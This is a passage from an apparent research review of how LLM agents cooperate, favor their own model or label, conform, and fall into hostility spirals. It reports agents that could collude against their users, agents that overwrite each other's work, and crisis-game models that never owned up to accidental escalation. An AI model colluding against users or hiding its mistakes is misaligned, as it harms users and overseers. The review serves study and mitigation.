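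Kingo provides a better test because it doesn't exist. If models disliked their real competitors, they should have treated Kingo more gently, but they didn't. GPT-4o's preference for itself over Kingo (92%) fell between its preferences for itself over Claude (91%) and Gemini (94%). Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for itself over Kingo (92%) also fell between its preferences for itself over Claude (90%) and GPT (99%). The models seem to have assigned the bad words to whichever name wasn't their own.

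The researchers also told GPT-4o that it was not Gemini, without saying what it was. It then preferred GPT to Gemini 77% and 82% of the time with two wordings, but only 38% with a third. This effect was weaker and less reliable than that of giving the model an identity. Lehr and colleagues compare this to people, whose attachment to their own group is usually stronger than their hostility to other groups.

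In a few runs on the chat websites, models put their own names after all 16 words, including "failure" and "dumb", and typically explained that attaching negative words to a competitor would be inappropriate. The researchers left these runs out of the main analysis, but including them didn't change the overall pattern.

The practical judgments can't settle the question, because each description praised one model and criticized the other. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o may have given Gemini's admirer a lower rating because the candidate admired Gemini or because the candidate called GPT overrated. Including a candidate who admired Gemini without mentioning GPT would have separated these two explanations. Still, GPT-4o gave Gemini's admirer an average rating of 4.98, which is about "slightly strong" on its scale and hardly hostile.

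Together, these results look like favor toward oneself. When an agent with this bias works with a competitor's model, the bias will mostly affect its trust, not its goodwill. In the stag hunt over the data format, an agent that cares only about its own points switches if it thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to switch successfully. Suppose it would put that chance at 78% for an unnamed partner but 73% for a competitor's model, because it expects slightly worse work. It then will not switch with the competitor's model, even though it bears that model no ill will. Good evidence that the partner's work is sound should persuade this agent to switch, but would do little to persuade a spiteful one.

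But associations and ratings are weak evidence of how a model would act. None of these models could help or harm a rival, and none had anything to lose by its answer. A direct test of hostility could use the money-burning game and vary whether the partner was a named competitor, a copy of the agent or an invented model like Kingo. Lehr and colleagues didn't run such a test. Long and Teplica measured conduct, but they compared how a model treated a partner given its own name with how it treated an unnamed AI, so their results can't show hostility to a particular competitor.

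### The argument for cooperating with a copy

If two agents run on the same model and face the same choice, they will probably choose alike. An agent that knows this might cooperate with its copy in a prisoner's dilemma even if it cares only about its own points.

Let *q* be the probability that agent B makes the same choice as agent A, whichever choice A makes. In the prisoner's dilemma over computing time, A can then expect:

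- 3*q* if it cooperates, because it gets 3 when B matches it and 0 when B doesn't
- *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*, if it defects, because it gets 1 when B matches it and 5 when B doesn't

Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, so *q* must be above 5/7, or about 71%. With *q* at 90%, A expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. With *q* at 60%, it expects 1.8 from cooperating and 2.6 from defecting.

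This reasoning belongs to evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by the outcomes that are likely given that one takes it. Causal decision theory counts only the outcomes the action causes. Its supporters object that A's choice doesn't affect B's, so A earns more by defecting whatever B does and whatever the value of *q*.

Defenders of the evidential view reply that an agent facing an exact copy will never get 5 or 0. Two evidential reasoners get 3 each, and two causal reasoners get 1 each. A causal reasoner can accept this and still argue that its partner was going to defect, so it would have got even less by cooperating. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute.

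Even on the evidential view, the argument for cooperating works only if B is more likely to cooperate when A does, and a record of agreement doesn't establish that. Suppose A and B each defect 90% of the time, independently of each other. They will make the same choice in 82% of rounds, well above 71%, because both usually defect. But B still cooperates only 10% of the time when A cooperates, so A can expect 0.3 points from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

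The threshold also depends on what B does when it doesn't match A. For *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) read the reasoning that language models wrote before playing. Most often, a model assumed that a partner who didn't match it would defect. A few models assumed that the partner would do the opposite of what they did. In the researchers' own theory, an agent that is considering abandoning a shared plan, such as mutual cooperation, asks how likely its partner is to abandon it too. Otherwise, the partner keeps cooperating. With the payoffs above, each of these three assumptions gives a different threshold.

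| If B doesn't match A, B | A expects from cooperating | A expects from defecting | Cooperating is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| does the opposite | 3*q* | 5 − 4*q* | *q* > 5/7 |
| cooperates anyway | 3 | 5 − 4*q* | *q* > 1/2 |
| defects anyway | 3*q* | 1 | *q* > 1/3 |

None of these thresholds requires goodwill. An indifferent agent that accepts the evidential argument will cooperate with a close enough copy. An agent that rejects the argument will cooperate with a cooperator only if its goodwill weight is above 2/3. So if a model cooperates more with its own kind, that is only weak evidence that it values their success.

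### Cooperation by similarity score

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to its partner, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and collected ten answers at each step. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and its reasoning tended to follow the causal objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven out of ten answers, then fell back to zero at higher scores. GPT-4o chose roughly at random.

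The cooperation seems to have been mostly selfish. Kundu and colleagues had another model search the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout. The idea that similar reasoners will make the same choice became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' joint welfare stayed mostly absent. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches its choice, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it is consistent with the models' choices, since an agent that simply valued its partner's points would have had some reason to cooperate at low scores too.

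The researchers also cite Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), who told agents whether their partner would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether agents expected their partner to reason the same way, not on whether they ran on the same model. Two agents from rival developers could therefore cooperate if each expected the other to reason the same way.

The models trusted similarity scores too easily. In one version, Kundu and colleagues said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a partner will play. Gemini and Claude cooperated at high scores anyway. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when the researchers said only that a score existed but was unavailable.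 The researchers mention a similar finding that people are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

Kundu and colleagues then computed real scores for five models from four developers and had the models play one another. Each agent saw only the score, so it couldn't react to a competitor's name. When the score was based on how often two models gave the same answers to moral or personality questions, the pairs captured a little over 70% of what they could gain by cooperating. When it was based on agreement on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were low and the pairs defected almost every time.

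The result changed again when the models judged the similarity themselves. After reading another model's answers and explanations on the same exam, they rated it as far more similar to themselves than the rate of matching answers suggested, and the pairs captured about 62% of the possible gain. The models were the same in each case, so whether they worked together depended on which comparison they saw.

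This makes similarity a risky basis for trust between agents with different principals. Someone could invent a high similarity score to get an agent to cooperate, then exploit that agent. Similarity was also much less effective in groups of more than two. Even where it works, similar agents could use it to collude against their users.

Models may be becoming more inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, more capable models viewed evidential decision theory more favorably. But these attitudes are self-reported, and GPT-5.4 mini, a recent model, rejected the argument entirely.

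### Playing against one's own name

Long and Teplica gave models a name instead of a number. Two players each received 10 points a round for 20 rounds and chose how many to put in a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it evenly, so for each point a player contributed, that player lost 0.2 points and the partner gained 0.8.

In a single round of this game, an agent that cares only about its own points should contribute nothing. A goodwill weight *a* above 0.25 makes contributing worthwhile, because 0.8*a* then exceeds 0.2. On the evidential view, an indifferent agent should also contribute if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its partner's contribution will rise with its own. So a model that likes its copies or expects them to behave as it does should give more when it thinks its partner is a copy.

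The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or a model with its own name. The second statement was false, since each model was playing the other member of its pair. The researchers instructed some models to prioritise collective welfare and others to maximise their own payoff, and gave the rest only the rules.

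The effect of telling a model that its partner was a copy of itself depended on its other instructions. Among models told to maximise their own payoff, Sonnet 4 contributed 3.0 to 3.9 points more per round when told that it was playing with a copy, Qwen3 2.6 to 4.2 more, and GPT-4o 1.2 to 3.0 more. Among models told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed about 2 points less with a supposed copy and Qwen3 2.3 to 3.4 less, while Sonnet 4's contribution changed by less than half a point. Llama 4 followed no clear pattern.

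Neither goodwill toward copies nor the evidential argument predicts that the models with cooperative instructions would give less. Long and Teplica suspect those models were wary of being exploited by an equally capable opponent, but the models rarely discussed their supposed copies in their reasoning.

The first experiment also reminded the models of the rules and the partner's name before every round, which may have affected the results. In one game, Sonnet 4's stated reasons included a complaint about the "SEVENTH reminder", which it took as a sign of increasing emphasis on competition. Long and Teplica therefore ran a second experiment with reworded prompts, no reminders and no request for reasons. No average difference in it exceeded 1.3 points. Sonnet 4's largest increase in the first experiment, 3.9 points, became a decrease of 0.3 points under the corresponding instructions. Long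 and Teplica see the second experiment as a weaker version of the first, but most of the extra generosity from the payoff-maximising models had disappeared.

In a third experiment, four real copies of the same model played together. When told to prioritise collective welfare, Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew the others were copies, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. When told to maximise their payoffs, copies of Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 more, but copies of Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant difference.

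Another reason GPT-4o's results are hard to interpret is that the prompts Long and Teplica quote name the partner but don't tell the model which model it is. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o often doesn't know this without help, so it may not have realised that "GPT-4o" meant itself. Sonnet 4 reliably knew its own family, which makes its results a fairer test. Those results changed direction with the wording and the number of players, so they don't show that Sonnet 4 has a stable goodwill weight for its own copies.

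### Copies that defect together

Copies of a model can also make the same choices without cooperating. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that could talk to one another while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. Anthropic gives no figures for this game and doesn't name the model, so the account is better treated as an observation than as a result.

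In another experiment from the same work, 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code exactly the same name. In another, several agents with no guidance on subject matter wrote short stories with the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

An agent that accepted the evidential argument would have seen this similarity as a reason to keep cooperating. These agents may instead have reasoned causally, each deciding that it was time to exploit its partners. If they knew which round was the last, the approaching end of the game could explain the timing. In Long and Teplica's 20-round games, for example, Llama 4 often stopped contributing near the end. Anthropic doesn't report whether its agents knew when the game would finish.

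Defecting together can do more damage than defecting alone. Suppose two agents play tit for tat, copying each other's last move, and get 3 points each a round while they cooperate. If one defects once by mistake, they will then take turns defecting, and with payoffs of 5 and 0 each will average 2.5 points a round. If both defect in the same round, both will keep defecting and get 1 point a round until one of them breaks the pattern. Copies of one model are more likely than two different models to slip in the same round, but they might also return to cooperating in the same round, which would take them straight back to 3 points each.

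## What visible model names do inside a team with one goal

If agents can see which model each teammate runs on, their team may split into factions even when everyone wins or loses together. Arbitrary color labels split teams about as much as company names do. Labels also change whose answers an agent believes. Neither effect requires hostility, and both may arise because agents use labels as a shortcut when they have little other information.

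### Groups with nothing behind them

People also form factions over trivial differences. In 1970, the psychologist Henri Tajfel published experiments in which he divided people into groups by criteria such as which abstract painter they preferred. Each participant then shared out money between other participants, knowing only their code numbers and groups. The groups had no shared history, and participants could not give money to themselves. They still tended to give more to members of their own group (the in-group) than to members of the other group (the out-group). Psychologists call these minimal groups because their members have only a label in common.

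An identity label, text that tells an agent which model, family or group another agent belongs to, could do the same to a team of AI systems. Developers may show agents such labels without intending them to matter, for example in a system prompt, an agent's name or a message header.

### Two games with a common goal

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with teams of 9, 12 and 25 agents. The agents ran on three, four or five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM, each from a different developer.

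The teams played two games. In Leader Election, every agent votes for one agent in each round, possibly itself. The team succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent. If two thirds of the remaining agents vote for the same one, it leaves. The team wins if it shrinks to the size of its smallest family before time runs out.

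In both games, each agent also chooses two others to send a short message to, and it sees only the messages it receives. An agent earns nothing by supporting its own family and loses nothing if the others vote it out. The agents have no assigned personalities or private goals.

The researchers changed only the labels between versions. In the first, agents knew each other only by number, such as "agent_3". In the second, each agent also saw its own model family and those of its peers. In the third, the researchers shuffled the family names, so an agent on a Qwen model might read that it was a Gemma agent. They then repeated the second and third versions with colors, such as teal and coral, in place of the family names. They ran each setting 50 times, and varied whether all families were the same size or one was larger than the rest.

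### How to measure a faction

The researchers first drew a network of agreement for each game. If agent A messages agent B in four rounds, and B copies A's vote in the round after three of them, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.75. Agents are favoring their own label if links between agents with the same label are stronger, on average, than links between agents with different labels.

That alone doesn't make a faction, because the team could still be one loose network. So the researchers also ran a standard algorithm that finds communities, meaning sets of agents that agree more with each other than with everyone else. The algorithm doesn't use the labels. The researchers then compared its communities with the labels using a score called adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. They called a setting factional only if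 both the links and the communities followed the labels more than chance could explain.

All 24 settings with family names were factional, whether the names were true or shuffled, while none of the 12 settings without names was. The table gives the scores for teams of nine agents, with three from each family.

| What agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 0.08 | 0.04 |
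| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Colors that matched the families | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Colors that didn't match the families | 0.28 | 0.95 |

Larger teams showed the same pattern, with somewhat lower scores for family names.

Shuffling the names showed that agents were reacting to the label and not to the model behind it. The communities in these games matched the true families much less closely, with scores of 0.03 to 0.29. Two settings still met the criterion for true families, but in those settings the family sizes forced all members of one true family to share a false label, so the two groupings overlapped.

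The agents also had little means of noticing a false label. When the researchers gave the models a false family name and then asked which family they belonged to, the models repeated the false name in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%. Text by its own family was slightly more predictable to each model than other text, which fits the familiarity explanation for self-preference. But this difference was there even when agents saw no labels and formed no factions.

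### What factions cost a team

On average, labeling models with their true family names lowered the success rate in the two games from 96% to 81%. Labeled teams also used 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

| Game | Agents | Success, numbers only | Success, true names | Rounds, numbers only | Rounds, true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
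| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 | 30.0 |

The averages for success and rounds leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was nearly impossible even without visible model names. Among the tasks they include, showing names lowered the success rate by only 4 percentage points in the smallest election but by more than 30 in Exclusion with 12 agents.

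The voting rules help explain the losses. With nine agents in three equal families, a leader needs seven votes. Any two families have only six, so the team can't finish until one candidate has votes from all three. In Exclusion with 12 agents in four equal families, a removal takes eight votes, so members of at least three families have to agree on a target. The team also has to make nine removals in 20 rounds, which leaves little time for deadlock.

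These effects can occur without any agent disliking another. If each agent slightly prefers a leader with its own label and waits a few rounds for the others to agree, the whole team will be slower.

In some messages, agents do treat model families as political factions. In one election with shuffled names, a Qwen agent that had been told it was "Gpt" withdrew its vote from a candidate labeled Qwen, explaining that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence". In a game of Exclusion, a GPT-OSS agent that believed it was Gemma proposed removing a "Gpt" agent first, to reduce that faction from three members to two. Without labels, no agent in the teams of 12 mentioned a model family.

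The prompts may have encouraged this. The instructions for Leader Election described the leader as the group's only direct channel to humans and asked each agent to judge who should represent the group. They also said that the process would end if nobody won, but didn't call this a loss. So an agent might reasonably have thought that the post was worth having and that a deadlock did little harm. The instructions for Exclusion did define a loss, yet the factions in that game were stronger. An agent there might still have wanted to avoid removal, even though it carried no penalty, and a bloc would have protected it.

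To see whether factions matter when a question has a right answer, Del Giudice and colleagues combined the election with GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions. Each agent stated its own answer in every round, and the elected leader's answer became the team's. Names again produced factions. Teams of nine got 75% of the questions right with true names and 82% without, and teams of 12 got 64% and 72%. (A team that elected nobody also failed the question.)

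In one of these games, an agent on a Qwen model had the right answer, B. It decided to back another Qwen agent, which had chosen C, because it believed Qwen models are usually reliable. The shared label also led it to message only Qwen agents. Both replied with C, and it changed its own answer to C. The team elected the agent it had backed and got the question wrong.

### What it means that colors work too

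A team can split without hostility toward a particular developer. Agents also split over colors, and no model has a reason to resent "coral". In Exclusion, colors produced even clearer factions than names did in most settings, while in Leader Election the color factions were usually somewhat weaker. Hostility toward a developer could still make a split worse, and these games can't rule that out. An agent might have learned from its training text, for example, that Google and OpenAI compete.

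The colors also show that a developer can't solve the problem by replacing company names with neutral code names, because a code name shared by every agent on one model becomes a label itself.

One explanation is that models learned from human writing that members of a group should stick together. Another is that the labels help agents choose. In each round, an agent has to pick two teammates to message and one to vote for, often with no good reason to prefer any of them, and a label gives it a reason. In a team with three agents per label, an agent can fill both message slots by picking the two teammates that share its label.

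Agents' habit of mostly messaging teammates who share their label could produce much of the measured factionalism, even if agents don't prefer those teammates' votes. Two agents can only form a link if one has messaged the other, so this habit would create communities along labels. The researchers also calculated how likely each agent was to adopt each teammate's vote. When labels were visible, agents leaned toward the votes of teammates who shared their label. But they had probably also received more messages from those teammates, and the messages may have persuaded them, rather than the shared label. An experimenter could separate the two effects by choosing each agent's message partners at random.

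Under either explanation, factionalism is weak evidence of hostility, because the rules require the team to remove someone and the target loses nothing. An agent that votes to remove a "Gpt" agent because of its label still singles it out for what it is.

### Whose answers an agent believes

Factions affect which teammates an agent works with. Labels can also affect how much weight an agent gives to what its teammates tell it, as the Qwen agent's mistake suggests. Psychologists have long studied a similar effect in people called conformity, in which a person gives up their own answer for the one most of their peers give.

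In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors in about 32% of trials. In 1990, Abrams and colleagues found that this figure was 58% when the actors belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when they belonged to another group.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a version of this experiment on 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They first asked each model a multiple-choice question on its own. If it answered correctly, they asked the question again in a new conversation and showed it the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The researchers had written those answers in advance, and no other agents took part.

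Without labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The researchers then divided the participants in three ways: into an arbitrary Group Blue and Group Green, into AI systems and humans, and into the model's own family and "GPT". The table shows how often the models switched when the majority came from their own group or the other one.

| Groups | Wrong majority from own group | Wrong majority from other group |
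|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI systems and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The models trusted their own group a little more than unlabeled participants, and on average they trusted the other group much less. Colors again had at least as much effect as model families.

For model families, the increase from 13.3% to 16.4% was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models showed an increase. The smallest Llama model was the main exception. It switched in about 41% of trials without labels and less often with any label. Leaving it out makes the increase significant, but the result then depends on the choice of models. The drop to 6.9% was significant for all 12 models together. Because the other family was always GPT, this drop could partly reflect what the models had learned about GPT specifically,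 but the drop was even larger for Blue and Green, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

Distrusting outsiders helped the models in this test because the majority was always wrong, but it would hurt them whenever the outsiders were right. Soffer and colleagues came close to testing that case by having one of the seven participants give the correct answer.

In Asch's experiments, a single correct dissenter reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The models behaved very differently. Without labels, one dissenter made almost no difference on average (14.1% instead of 13.3%). With labels, it depended on who dissented:

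- When six members of the model's own family gave the wrong answer and one GPT participant gave the right one, the model chose the wrong answer in 21.6% of trials, compared with 16.4% when all seven were wrong.
- When six GPT participants gave the wrong answer and one member of the model's own family gave the right one, the figure fell from 6.9% to 3.2%.
- When the dissenter belonged to the same group as the majority, the figures hardly changed.

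So a correct objection from an outsider made the models more likely to repeat their own group's mistake. Suppose several review agents on one model approve a faulty code change, and an agent on a competitor's model correctly objects. If the result carries over, the objection could make the agent in charge more likely to accept the change. But an objection in a real review would usually come with reasons, while the participants in this experiment gave only a letter.

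The results are easier to explain by trust than by goodwill, because nobody gained or lost anything from the model's answer. But the trust was misplaced, since the label "Group Green" doesn't indicate whether a participant knows chemistry. A model trying to answer correctly has no reason to consider the color.

### When reasoning helps

All the figures above come from models that had to answer with a single letter. When the researchers let the models explain their reasoning first, the models followed an unlabeled wrong majority in only 6.7% of trials. They followed a wrong majority labeled as their own family in 8.1% of trials and one labeled as GPT in 4.7%, and neither rate differed significantly from the unlabeled one. The backfire effect of the outsider's objection was also no longer significant for model families.

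Reasoning doesn't always prevent factions. The agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games often reasoned at great length before each move and still divided along their labels. The task may explain the difference. On a chemistry question, reasoning gives a model grounds for its answer that don't depend on its peers. But reasoning can't show which of nine similar agents should lead, so the label remains one of the few grounds for choosing.

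In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that agents rely on labels when they lack better grounds. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B invented human characters to play. Each agent answered a question and then heard from two peers, one with a similar character and one with a different one. Even when both peers were wrong, the agent adopted the similar peer's answer more often than the other's. The bias grew as the characters became more alike, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions. Across 57 school and university subjects, GPT-4o showed more of this bias in subjects where its initial answers were less accurate (correlation of −0.70).

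A character tells an agent more than a color does, which makes the result harder to interpret. An agent told to play a retired farmer might side with another farmer because it thinks its character would. The agents in the election games weren't playing characters, so their behavior is better evidence about ordinary teams.

Agents can also misplace trust when nobody carries a group label. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* includes tests in which a source lied, and others in which each agent held facts that its teammates lacked, so the group could find the best answer only by pooling them (psychologists call this a hidden profile). In these tests, the agents' trust in others didn't match how reliable the others were. Favoritism can't explain this, because there were no groups to favor, and hiding model names wouldn't help such a team. It would need ways to check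 what a source says and to bring out facts that only one member has.

### When favoring a teammate costs something

In all the experiments so far, an agent could favor its own group without giving anything up. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) argues that this makes the effect of labels look larger than it is.

Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate test decisions. In one version of the test, the agent had to give all ten points away, while in the other it could keep any points it didn't give. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to its own group minus those it gave to the other. The experiment covered 15 models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

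In some test decisions, the models couldn't see the record of the ten rounds, which isolated the effect of the label. For GPT-4.1 mini, the label alone added 6.2 points of favoritism when giving was free, but only 1.8 when the model had to give something up. All 12 OpenAI models that reacted strongly to labels when giving was free reacted much less when it wasn't.

In the costly version, what agents had seen during the ten rounds mattered more than the label. It added another 3.8 points to GPT-4.1 mini's favoritism, and about 3.5 to 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents extended this favoritism even to strangers who carried the right label. For the smaller models, the size of the effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4.1 mini's 3.8-point increase disappeared when Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose.

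Chen then replaced the real history with invented histories. When agents read that everyone had always split the points evenly, their favoritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points. When they read that their own group had always favored the other group, all 15 OpenAI models did the same. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, favored its own group by 9.0 points after reading that each group favored itself, and the other group by the same amount after reading that each favored the other.

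An agent with a fixed attachment to its group wouldn't change sides like this. Chen concludes that the agents were copying what they had seen their group do. The goodwill weights these models gave to each group came largely from their recent history.

Agents also took individual conduct into account. In one invented history, each group favored its own members, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy toward the agent and one outsider had been generous to it. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the member of their own group. An individual's good record may therefore matter more than its group label, at least for capable models.

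However, an agent with no record does badly. In a related test, 11 of the 15 models gave about 9 points to an established member of their group and about 1 to a newcomer. Chen attributes this to the newcomer having no record to reward, not to hostility. But the result may look much like hostility to an agent that joins a team of strangers running on another model.

Some of the newest models seemed to ignore labels, partly because they had shared evenly from the start and so had never seen anyone do otherwise. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds of play, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved similarly. But after an invented history in which each group favored itself, Astra favored its own group by 5.6 points, Sonnet 5.5 by 5.7, and Opus 5.5 by only 0.8.

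These results suggest two cautions about the election games. Agents in those games gave up nothing by supporting a teammate with the same label, and Chen found that labels had the most effect under that condition. The models were also fairly small, so teams of leading models might not split into blocs on their own. A leading model that joined a team already voting in blocs might still copy that pattern, but nobody has tested this yet. Chen also used only arbitrary labels, so the results don't show how these models would treat a named competitor.

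### Hiding the labels

If visible model names divide a team, the obvious remedy is to hide them. Developers may object that they need the names to find out which model wrote a change that broke the software, and that a manager may want to give mathematical work to the model that is best at it.

Del Giudice and colleagues answer that the agents themselves don't need to know each other's models. An orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks and passes messages between agents, can record which model runs each agent and use that record to assign work, find faults and hold someone responsible. The agents would see only what is relevant to the task, such as what a teammate can do.

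A team can hide its agents' model families and still tell the agents apart. In the games without labels, every agent still had its own number, so agents could remember that agent_7 had broken a promise, and the orchestrator could look up which model agent_7 was. No factions formed in those games, so the harm seems to come from labels that several agents share.

Some researchers go further and hide who wrote what. According to Del Giudice and colleagues, *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2026) reports that agents debating a question weighed their own earlier answers differently from a peer's, and that removing the signs of which answers were their own reduced this bias. Hiding authorship may suit a debate, where only the arguments should count, but it would suit shared code less well, because an agent often has to ask a module's author what the module was meant to do.

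Descriptions of what an agent can do might also become new labels. Soffer and colleagues tested one such description, a claim that a participant was "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited". When a wrong majority had this credential and the models had none of their own, they followed the majority in 19.6% of trials instead of 13.3%. When the majority lacked the credential, they followed it in only 6.2%. The claim was a single sentence that the models couldn't check. Any agent could gain influence by making a similar claim, so descriptions of an agent's abilities should come from the orchestrator, not the agent. Even a true description might divide a team if several agents shared it, but Del Giudice and colleagues didn't test this.

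Agents might also reveal their own identities. Without labels, the models in the election games named their own family in only 35% of answers, which made it easy to keep that information from them. But Lehr and colleagues found that newer reasoning models nearly always correctly identify their own family. These models could mention it in a message or sign their code with it, and the orchestrator would have to remove such references.

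Two other measures don't require hiding model names. Soffer and colleagues suggest that each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, so that labels can't affect its first judgment. Lei and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge arguments on their logic and ignore who made them. This worked better than two more elaborate prompts, but in Lehr and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction did little to stop models from preferring their own names. Such an instruction is easy to try, but a developer would have to check that it works for their models and task.

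All these measures assume that one organisation controls the whole team. The two programmers whose agents share a codebase have no common orchestrator, and each might want to know whether the other's agent runs on a model with a poor record. They could agree to have their code host replace model names with individual numbers and keep the key. Otherwise, either agent may find the other's model named in the code's history.

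## How interference is taken for hostility, and how agents stop fighting

An agent can treat another as an enemy without knowing which model it runs on. Suppose the two programmers' agents both use a file that stores dates. Agent A changes the date format to suit its own half of the software, and agent B's half stops working. If B concludes that A broke it on purpose, B may restore the old format and remove A's permission to edit the file. Although A meant no harm, B's response is aimed at A. If A then deletes B's changes, B will take this as proof that A was hostile from the start.

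The loop starts when an agent sees its work undone, wrongly infers hostile intent and retaliates. The retaliation gives the other agent real evidence of hostility, so the loop can continue without another mistaken inference.

Agents that share code have many chances to start such a loop. When Anthropic had several agents try to get the Linux kernel to compile, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes, even though they had a common goal. The agents in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment also erased each other's edits, often because an agent mistook another's edits for failed attempts at its own job.

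### Spirals and hostile attribution

States can fall into the same loop. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described a spiral model, in which states exaggerate one another's hostility even though they could settle their differences. One state arms to defend itself, and its neighbour sees weapons that could also be used to attack, so it arms too. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, defines a spiral as any conflict that feeds itself in this way. According to the NonZero Newsletter, Jervis stressed that this can happen even if everyone sees the situation accurately, because defences that could also be used to attack are a real threat. He contrasted the spiral model with a deterrence model, in which an aggressor starts a war because it underestimates how willing others are to fight. According to lecture notes from MIT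 OpenCourseWare, the choice between rewards and punishments is then crucial, since one may work while the other makes things worse. Blocking agent A from the file would be sensible if A were a saboteur, but if A is only careless, the block turns it into an opponent.

Psychologists call the tendency to see hostile intent in ambiguous acts hostile attribution bias. The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire tests for it by describing small mishaps, such as a new colleague walking past without saying hello, and asking people why the other person did it. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (2025), which used language models to score people's answers, draws on a long line of research into the bias and aggression in children and adults. A person with a strong bias would respond to the changed date format much as agent B did.

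Language models don't seem to have this bias in general. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) asked models to judge the motives of a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the doctor reported the colleague, Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models all saw less intent to harm the colleague than human participants did. Gemma also explained, in its own words, why an employee in a similar story had acted as he did. At most 1% of its answers mentioned a wish to hurt, humiliate or take revenge on his colleagues, compared with between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on how the employee responded.

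But Gemma readily inferred malice when it had a reason to. It mentioned a malicious motive in 55% to 93% of its answers when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, and in 0% to 7% when they added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair. An agent whose work keeps disappearing may see that as a reason to infer malice too. Wu and Shi's models were judging a stranger in a story, though, and had lost nothing themselves, so it is unclear how charitable they would be in a shared codebase.

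In a more adversarial setting, models did mistake accidents for intent. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play the two sides of a simulated nuclear crisis. In 18 of 21 games, an accident made a side escalate further than it had chosen to. The researchers privately told that side's model about the accident and prompted it to consider signaling this to its opponent, but no model ever said that the escalation was unintended. Opponents took the accidents as signs of character. One Gemini model noted that its opponent had gone beyond its stated intentions in four of the last five turns and concluded that the opponent was willing to break international norms to avoid looking weak.

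The study calls this the fundamental attribution error, which means explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The opponents had some excuse, since nobody told them about the accidents and it is reasonable to fear a nuclear rival. Even so, the side that had the accident could have tried to correct the mistake with a single sentence.

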